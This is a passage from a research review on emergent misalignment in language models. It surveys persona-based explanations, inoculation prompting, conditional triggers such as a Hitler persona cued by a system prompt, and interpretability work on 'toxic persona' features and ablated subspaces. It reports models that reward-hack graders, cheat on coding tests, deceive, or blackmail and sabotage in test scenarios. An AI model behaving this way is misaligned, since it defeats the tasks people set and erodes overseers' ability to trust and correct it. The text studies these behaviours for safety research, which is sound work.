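| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +2.5 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | +3.8 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
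| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

All three Gemma models became more misaligned while refusing slightly more often, which a general loss of refusals can't explain. Gemma-3-12B also became slightly more capable, so lost capability is not an obvious explanation for its misalignment. Ministral became less capable and refused less often, so the causes are harder to separate in its case.

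Refusal and misalignment are somewhat related in these results. The two models with the largest falls in refusal also had the largest shifts in misalignment. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.66. Without Ministral it is only −0.31, and there are too few models to be confident in either figure.

Part of the connection comes from how the benchmark scores refusals. In four categories (dangerous content, weapons, toxic content and hostility to humans), it counts a refusal as good behaviour, so a model that merely stopped refusing would look more misaligned. In the other four, it excludes refusals and compares the remaining answers with a reference, so a rise in measured misalignment is better evidence of something other than lost refusals. In the Gemma-3 models, the shift was far larger for deception than for dangerous content. But deception rates were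 already 46% to 70% before fine-tuning, and the formula makes a given rise look larger when the starting rate is high.

The matched controls are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning in general erodes safety training. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings, and misalignment barely rose. The control for the other dataset, insecure code, used secure code with mostly different prompts. After training on insecure code, these models' average misalignment rate on the original eight questions rounded to zero, so the dataset behind Giordani's hypothesis is an unusually weak cause of emergent misalignment in them.

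Other parts of the benchmark call for caution. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Coherence fell noticeably in six of the eight models, and since the scores cover only coherent answers, they may not represent a model's overall behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because LoRA did not modify an important part of its unusual architecture.

The benchmark also suggests that emergent misalignment may not be a single change. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Lost safety training could therefore explain some of these behaviours but not others. It is a plausible cause when a model gives more dangerous instructions on request, but a poor one when a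 model lies more and still refuses as often as before.

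## Does bad training data change the character the model adopts?

According to the persona explanation, fine-tuning changes which character the model imitates, whatever the subject of the question. Training on insecure code would therefore cause wider damage because one malicious person might favour insecure code, hiring a hitman and enslaving humans, even though nothing about Python connects the three.

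### Training answers as evidence

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, is the main statement of this view. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, because continuing a story requires predicting what the people in it would do. If David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, the model has to represent that motive to predict what he would do next. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it responds to a user. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and mainly aim to name it and collect the evidence.

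According to one explanation, training a model on an answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious. The same reasoning applies to traits unrelated to harm. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if speaking in the 19th century.

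In symbols, the probability of answer $a$ to request $u$ is a weighted average over characters $c$:

$$p(a\mid u)=\sum_c p(c\mid u)\;p(a\mid c,u).$$

Fine-tuning can make an insecure answer more probable in two ways. It can raise $p(c\mid u)$ for characters who would write insecure code, or it can change $p(a\mid c,u)$ so that the helpful character writes it too. Only a change of the first kind would bring the character's other habits along. If each weight $p(c\mid u)$ depends on a score $z_c$ through the usual softmax formula, the gradient for that score is

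$$\frac{\partial \log p(a\mid u)}{\partial z_c}=p(c\mid a,u)-p(c\mid u).$$

A training step thus raises a character's score if the answer makes that character more likely than before, and lowers it if less likely. Bayes' rule gives $p(c\mid a,u)$.

### An example with Bayes' rule

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is careless or malicious, and 99% that it is conscientious. Suppose also that each insecure answer is nine times likelier from the careless or malicious character. Each independent example multiplies the odds by nine, so after three of them the odds are

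$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 9^3\approx 7.4,$$

which is a probability of about 88%. After one example it was 8%, and after two 45%.

A conscientious assistant would also write insecure code if the user asked for it to show a class. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the probability stays near 1% no matter how many examples follow. This is how the persona account explains the educational-code control.

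These numbers are illustrative and do not measure any model. Taken literally, they predict too large an effect, because 6,000 independent examples would leave no doubt about the character, whereas GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the broader set of questions after training on insecure code. The examples are far from independent, since they repeat much the same evidence. "Careless or malicious" also covers two different characters. If the careless one starts out ten times as probable and both write insecure code equally often, no amount of insecure code changes that ratio, and the probability of the malicious one never exceeds about 9%. That would fit a low misalignment rate, but other starting numbers would fit a high one, so the account predicts the direction of the change much better than its size. A forum post, *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, does use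 a similar idea to predict that the misalignment rate should be higher when the training examples break norms more plainly.

Marks and colleagues think equating fine-tuning with this kind of updating goes too far. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers a task the model prefers if a coin lands heads and a harmful task if it lands tails, and had it continue the user's words. It gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such texts, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Training had evidently changed how the model writes the user's words as well as the assistant's.

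They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. When a Claude model contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8, they suggest that it is portraying the Assistant badly, as an actor might with inconsistent stage directions. They may be right, but this makes the account hard to refute, because anyone defending it can blame poor acting for behaviour that fits no plausible character. Tests are more useful when the account predicts the result in advance.

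### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training on bad answers damages a model's safety by implying that the model has a bad character, then requests that give another reason for those answers should prevent the damage. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They take examples that show an unwanted behaviour, add to each request an instruction asking for that behaviour, and leave the answers unchanged. After training, they test the model without the instruction. In one experiment they trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model, entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value and failed on other inputs. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. With two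 of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to hacking did much worse, so the difference between the training and test prompts can't alone explain the benefit.

The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. The persona account predicts this, because an answer that the helpful character would already give on request is not evidence about the model's character.

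Other details fit the character explanation less well. Before training, none of the instructions made Qwen-2 hack, so its helpful character did not yet hack on request, but the method still worked. Telling Gemma 2B to "respond" as if the user's solution was correct worked far worse than telling it to "behave" as if it was, although agreeing with the user reflects much the same character in either case. Most of the tests also measured the trained behaviour, not new misbehaviour on other subjects. Much of this could be explained without characters if the instruction simply leaves less for the model to learn in its weights.

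### When the old behaviour comes back

If the training requests can explain the bad answers, the model may have learned to give such answers only in response to similar requests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by rewording the eight questions from the insecure-code study, or adding a system prompt, to make them resemble the training data. For models trained on code, the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The table gives misalignment rates on the eight questions.

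| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code requested for a class | near 0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
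| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.4% |

The result in the first row weakens the educational-code control. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code with the same rewording had misalignment rates near zero, so the misalignment came from the insecure answers even though users had asked for them. The effect barely appears in GPT-4o, the model used in the original control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also casts doubt on the control. After 180 training steps, its three educational-code models had misalignment rates of 4.5% to 7.3%, compared with 1.8% to 4.3% for its three insecure-code models. The intervals overlap widely and the educational-code models were less coherent, so these results don't clearly show that a legitimate purpose helped.

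The misbehaviour that returns in these tests is broader than the behaviour the model was trained on. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so that a malicious character appears when the prompt contains the right cue. In the formula above, this means that $p(c\mid u)$ has changed for some requests and hardly at all for others. The persona account can accommodate this, but it then loses its original advantage of explaining why training on one subject should affect all the others.

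The cues that bring out a character don't always look like evidence about it. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that contained 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. They used the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. The model almost never gave its name as Hitler without that prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. Some of the models also did so often under the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". That instruction should count as evidence against Hitler, so the wording the two prompts share is a better explanation than an inference about who is speaking. The rates varied greatly between training runs, and another inoculation prompt did not produce such loose triggers. The models still adopted a recognisable character,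 which suggests that a model can store a persona but select it using superficial cues.

### Reward hacking without bad examples

In all these experiments somebody wrote the bad answers, but reinforcement learning can produce them unintentionally, because it rewards a model that finds a way to cheat the grader. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to the summary of that work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to hack Anthropic's own coding environments became misaligned on unrelated matters.

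According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting substantially reduced this misalignment. After further training on human preferences, the model still misbehaved in some contexts but not in others. Both results fit the persona account, which holds that learning to cheat leads a model to adopt the character of a cheater unless its instructions permit the cheating. They matter more in practice than the insecure-code results because the hacking arose in the kind of training that companies use.

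Dubiński and colleagues also examined whether inoculation is safer when a model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt asking for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight questions were misaligned under the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

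### Bad advice or a bad character?

If fine-tuning spreads a character, training on answers that display a bad character should do more damage than training on answers that are merely wrong. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They had a model answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the manner of an "evil" character. For comparison, they used the incorrect advice that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had used to misalign GPT-4o.

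Training on the evil answers led to much more misalignment than training on the incorrect ones, which led to almost none. The evil answers also left scores on the MMLU knowledge test nearly unchanged, while the incorrect ones lowered them, so damaged knowledge can't be what makes the models trained on evil answers malicious. Training on data showing a sycophantic character, or one that invents facts, also gave models those habits on other subjects, and the effect was stronger than with the evil data.

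The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the evil answers express ill will openly. A model can learn to be hostile to the user directly from the text, and apply that to cars as well as health, without inferring who would talk like that. The misalignment score also counts only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so it is more likely to detect the effects of the evil data than those of a dataset of mistakes. Emergent misalignment is puzzling because malice arises from data that never express it, and this experiment found almost no such effect. The results do support the forum post's prediction that more obvious violations produce more misalignment.

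*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that fine-tuning causes such changes by damaging the model's ability to keep its characters apart, not just by selecting a worse character. To distinguish these explanations, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep giving its earlier questionnaire answers when told to play various other characters. If the Assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, the selection of a worse character would be enough to explain the change.

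### How close the training prompt is to the default

Some behaviours learned under one prompt spread to other prompts and some don't, so a theory of personas should predict which will spread. For example, OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt, and its chatbot began to mention goblins under other personas too, which OpenAI had not intended.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, cite this case and propose that one default persona, the character a model adopts without special instructions, influences all the others. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default should then change the model everywhere, while training under a prompt that evokes a remote character should have a more local effect. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users or hack tests. With 15 system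 prompts for each behaviour, this made 120 models. They measured how narrowly a behaviour stayed with its training prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ by

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}})-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}B(s),$$

where $B(s)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$, and $S$ is the set of other prompts. A behaviour that appears in 90% of answers under the training prompt and 30% under the others scores 60.

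To locate each prompt's persona, the researchers placed each of 10,000 web texts after the prompt and averaged the model's activations at the texts' last tokens. The further this average was from the default persona's average before fine-tuning, the more narrowly the behaviour spread afterwards. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

They then deliberately moved a "playful" prompt towards the default. Before teaching the new behaviour, they used unrelated web text to train the model to respond under the playful prompt as it did under another prompt. The table shows the resulting narrowness scores.

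| Playful prompt trained to match | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| a "competitor" prompt | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| an "angel" prompt | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| an "amnesiac" prompt | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

Matching the default character made all three behaviours spread more widely than matching any other character. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the distance themselves. But the effect on goblins was small, and a low score can also mean that the model barely learned the behaviour.

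It is less clear that the distance measures a persona. When the model responds to the playful prompt as it does to no prompt, training with that prompt amounts to training without one, and the trained behaviour should spread whether or not a character is involved. The default may also lie near the middle of the 15 prompts, in which case closeness to it would partly measure closeness to the test prompts. The experiments also follow only a single behaviour from one prompt to another, so they don't show that training a model to mention goblins makes it malicious.

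Zhao and colleagues also used the idea to limit reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, they penalised changes in the model's answers under a reference persona. Hacking fell from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Distillation had preserved refusals in a similar way, so the benefit may come from limiting changes to the model's outputs rather than from protecting a character in particular.

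### What misaligned models report about themselves

A model that had adopted a malicious character might also describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, looked for such self-descriptions in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it separately on insecure code and on bad financial, medical, legal, security and extreme-sports advice. To measure harmful behaviour, they asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one answer scoring above 3 out of 5 for harmfulness.

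Several tests measured the models' self-concept. Each model rated its own alignment. It also chose 150 times between a clearly aligned and a clearly misaligned description of an AI system, picking the one that resembled it more. In another test, it compared its own answer to a question with an artificial alternative and picked the one it would be more likely to give.

The models fell into two groups, which Weckauff and colleagues call coherent personas and inverted personas. The coherent group, trained on financial, medical and sports advice, chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials and gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions. These models recognized their own harmful answers 88% to 99% of the time, but recognized their harmless ones no better than chance. The inverted group, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, chose the aligned description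 every time, although they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively. The insecure-code model identified 97% of its harmless answers as its own, but only 14% of its harmful ones. The researchers found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B.

"Inverted" slightly overstates the contrast, because these three models still rated themselves as more misaligned than the original model did. They scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means full self-assessed misalignment. The recognition test results for both groups can also be explained more simply. A model that tends to choose the more harmful of two answers will label its harmful answers as its own and the rest as not its own, without recognising any of them.

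#### Is a self-description evidence of a cause?

Asking a model whether it is misaligned doesn't test the persona account, because the account allows for either answer. A model playing a frank villain would say yes, and one playing a deceitful villain would say no. A model could also call itself misaligned simply because it has learned to pick bad options and the misaligned description is the bad option. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious assistant can describe itself consistently without any access to its internal states.

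Weckauff and colleagues came close to testing whether a model's self-description causes its harmful behaviour. They trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then on the bad advice. Adding the first step raised the models' self-assessed misalignment but left their harmful answers almost unchanged. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. Both results suggest that a model's self-description can change without its behaviour changing.

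The results are still evidence against the simplest persona explanation, in which every bad dataset leads the model to adopt the same evil character, including that character's view of itself. Asking a model whether it is misaligned is also an unreliable test, because the security and legal models would both have passed it despite being among the most harmful of the six.

### Does good conduct spread too?

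If training on bad answers leads a model to adopt a bad character, training on good conduct in one field should improve its conduct in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which a grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple tests, 30 of the gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

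In a stricter version, the 5% contained only health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On the test derived from the insecure-code study, the gain from 0.840 to 0.877 was too small to distinguish from chance.

A further control shows that the reward mattered. A model trained on the same multi-subject conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model trained with the beneficial reward improved significantly on seven. The persona account can explain the difference, because almost any assistant would give a helpful answer, so such an answer gives little evidence of character compared with one that admits an awkward truth under pressure. But honesty about a medical study and honesty about a coding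 test are similar enough that a habit of honesty could carry over without a change of character, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, that do well on one alignment test do well on others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but much less than one would expect if a single good or bad character decided most of the results.

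Training a model in good conduct may also protect it against later damage. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, scores on the misalignment test fell by 0.08 for a model that had earlier been trained on beneficial traits with reinforcement learning, and by 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that any long reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, since the second model had none.

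#### Reasons and examples

In Anthropic's experiments, the effect of good examples depended heavily on their content. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of them. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered this only to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

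Training Claude on 3 million tokens in which the assistant advises users about their dilemmas, rather than facing its own, matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios. Claude also did better on a broader automated assessment. Nearly all the benefit came from having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character Claude is meant to have. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

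Two further findings favour the persona account. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the material contained no examples of the task. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good conduct were tied to a particular character. Kutasov and colleagues also report the reverse of inoculation, in which good answers improved the model more when the training prompt told it to be ruthless. This is what one would expect from Bayes' rule, since behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

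Bayes' rule also suggests that good conduct should spread less easily than bad. If the Assistant already has a 99% chance of being conscientious, an answer that a conscientious character is twice as likely to give as a bad one raises that chance only to 99.5%. In the earlier example, one insecure answer raised the chance of a bad character from 1% to 8%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code therefore added little evidence about the Assistant's character.

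Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who had helped write the main statement of the persona account ten months earlier, also listed cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AI systems. By December, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. A character that varies with context could explain both the broad gains and the narrow ones, but the persona account doesn't yet predict which contexts a given lesson will affect.

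## Can a misaligned persona be found and controlled inside the model?

If fine-tuning changes which character a model adopts, the change should be visible in the model's activations, and reversing it should restore the model's behaviour. In several models, researchers have found directions in the activations that partly fit this prediction. Adding one can make an ordinary model malicious, and removing one can make a misaligned model behave better. But even if a direction can control a behaviour, fine-tuning may have produced that behaviour in another way.

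### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions taken from a very long list:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i(h)\,d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i(h)$ measures how active that feature is. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum stays close to the original activation while nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B turns each list of 4,096 numbers into about 131,000 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

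Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose on the 44 questions used to measure misalignment. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

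### The toxic persona feature

The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen laughing about their attacks on English towns. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, so OpenAI's researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the model trained on bad legal advice, according to *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

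The researchers selected these ten features for their ability to misalign the model, so that ability is not an independent finding. But they didn't select the features for their meaning, and the toxic persona feature turned out to represent the kind of character that the persona account predicts. Reasoning models provided separate evidence. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", whereas the original model's often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

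Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or mock understatement, which suggests that more than one persona is involved. A satirical persona, like a toxic one, might tell someone never to see a doctor. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase them. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and also showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. No single feature produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

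### Detecting misalignment from features

In these experiments, the toxic persona feature rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. But the researchers had found the feature by studying some of the same models, so this was not a test on new cases.

They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared on the 44 questions when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%. A small amount of bad data can therefore change the model internally without affecting its score on the questions. Each mixture produced a separate model, however, so this doesn't show that the feature can forecast a later change in the same model. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions but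 was more deceptive in other tests, so the feature's higher activity did accompany worse behavior.

A developer who doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect has no questions designed to reveal it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. Someone would have to read those 100 to notice them, and the researchers don't know whether their method for finding which features cause harm would work without the questions.

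### Features of a helpful assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Many of the features that best repaired misaligned models were related to giving advice or answering questions.

The feature that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was also the most effective at repairing the misaligned models. Adding it brought both the misalignment score and incoherence below 1% in all of them, whereas the other repairing features increased incoherence. In chats, the feature is most active at the end of the marker that opens each assistant response, and steering towards it produces clear, neutral, practical advice.

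This result seems to support the erosion hypothesis, since a weakened assistant feature means some effect of the earlier training has faded. But subtracting many of the best repairing features from the original GPT-4o did little to misalign it. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protective and the toxic persona features as active drivers of misalignment. Weakening the assistant may make it easier for another character to take over, but does not seem to be enough by itself.

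The success of steering in repairing the models is weaker evidence about what caused the bad behaviour. Steering adds the same vector at every token, which could override bad behaviour whatever its cause. Replaying refusals similarly lowers the attack success rate regardless of what raised it. Adding back only as much activity as each model had lost would test more directly whether that loss contributed to the bad behaviour.

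### Features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open models. They compared models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes caused by the subject matter alone. They then chose features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. The table gives misalignment rates on the eight questions from the insecure-code study, counting only steering that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

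| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, but random ones almost never did. In three of the models, the researchers steered with 50 random features from the same set of strongly shifted features. The random features' highest misalignment rates averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The descriptions are therefore somewhat informative about what the features do.

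Features that had shifted more did not reliably cause more misalignment, and features that caused more misalignment were not reliably better at removing it. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair fine-tuned models across all three fields, so their misalignment probably did not depend on those features alone. Restoring weakened features reduced misalignment here too. In Llama fine-tuned on bad medical advice, adding back a feature for the assistant's statements about its role lowered the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%.

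### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from a named trait such as "evil", whereas an autoencoder produces a large set of features that researchers then have to interpret. Given a short description of the trait, an automated procedure writes system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it. The procedure collects the model's answers under both sets of prompts and subtracts one average activation from the other, as in the method for finding the refusal direction.

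*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a way to monitor and control a model's traits without retraining. If the model's activations move along a trait's vector, it should show more of that trait, and subtracting the vector should suppress it.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also summarise uses of the vectors before and during fine-tuning. Before training, a developer can project the training answers onto a vector to predict which data will push a model towards the trait, then screen those data out. During training, adding the vector to the activations can keep the model from acquiring the trait. The added vector already produces the shift needed to fit the bad examples, so the weights need to change less in that direction.

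Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether such a vector controls emergent misalignment, using one they built in Qwen2.5-32B without data from misaligned models. Adding it to the ordinary instruct model raised the misalignment rate on the eight questions to 11.5%. But removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment, so that model did not appear to rely on the vector. Removing a direction extracted from the model's own answers roughly halved its misalignment.

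### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

A direction taken from an already misaligned model may only reflect the result of that model's training. Nadaf avoided this problem in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) by extracting the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

The method gives the model the same response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response tokens are identical, any difference between their activations must come from the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with many responses in each of four domains and kept the four main directions of difference for each domain.

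The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 across domains, where 1 would mean identical subspaces and chance gives 0.0008. But a contrast between writing styles produced a higher overlap, 0.801, so overlap alone doesn't identify a persona. The persona directions shared across domains overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182, so they mostly capture something other than style.

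#### Removing and adding the subspace

During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf ablated the subspace at every step by replacing each activation $h$ with $h-UU^{\top}h$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. This extends the ablation of a single refusal direction to several directions.

The table shows the main results. Each row has its own comparison, and the rates come from the eight standard questions and a wider set.

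| Intervention | Misalignment rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the model before any fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | no misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

Adding the subspace in increasing amounts to a model with no bad training gave misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers were coherent. The subspace is therefore enough to produce misalignment without such training. Removing it from an already misaligned model cut the rate by only 36%, so either that model also expresses misalignment in other ways or removal works less well after training.

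More surprisingly, misalignment still developed when Nadaf changed each gradient $G$ to $G-UU^{\top}G$, which prevented the trained matrices from learning to write directly into the subspace. Blocking direct writing doesn't necessarily keep the subspace inactive, because the matrices can write into other directions that later layers turn into activity in the subspace. Nadaf trained two kinds of weight matrix in this experiment and seven in the activation experiment, so the two removal experiments are not exact counterparts. In a further run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, and the misalignment rate still reached 11.5%.

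#### What the removal may have destroyed

The removal that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained to give. A measure of how well it had learned that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf based this measure on the same judge's alignment scores used to measure misalignment, so the fall is not an independent finding. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless adviser, in which case it had learned no narrow behavior that could generalize.

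The comparison with random directions is also weaker than it looks, because removing them should barely disturb the model. Even eight random directions out of 5,120 would hold only about 0.16% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona subspace may hold much more. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. Nadaf did rule out one alternative explanation, that the removal works by damaging the direction associated with the assistant. Misalignment stayed at 0.0% when the removed subspace was at right angles to that direction.

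#### Insecure and educational code

Nadaf also tested whether the first training step already reflects the apparent intent of the person who wrote the code. The test used pairs of misaligned and decent answers to the same question, and measured how far one step would raise the log-probability of the first relative to the second:

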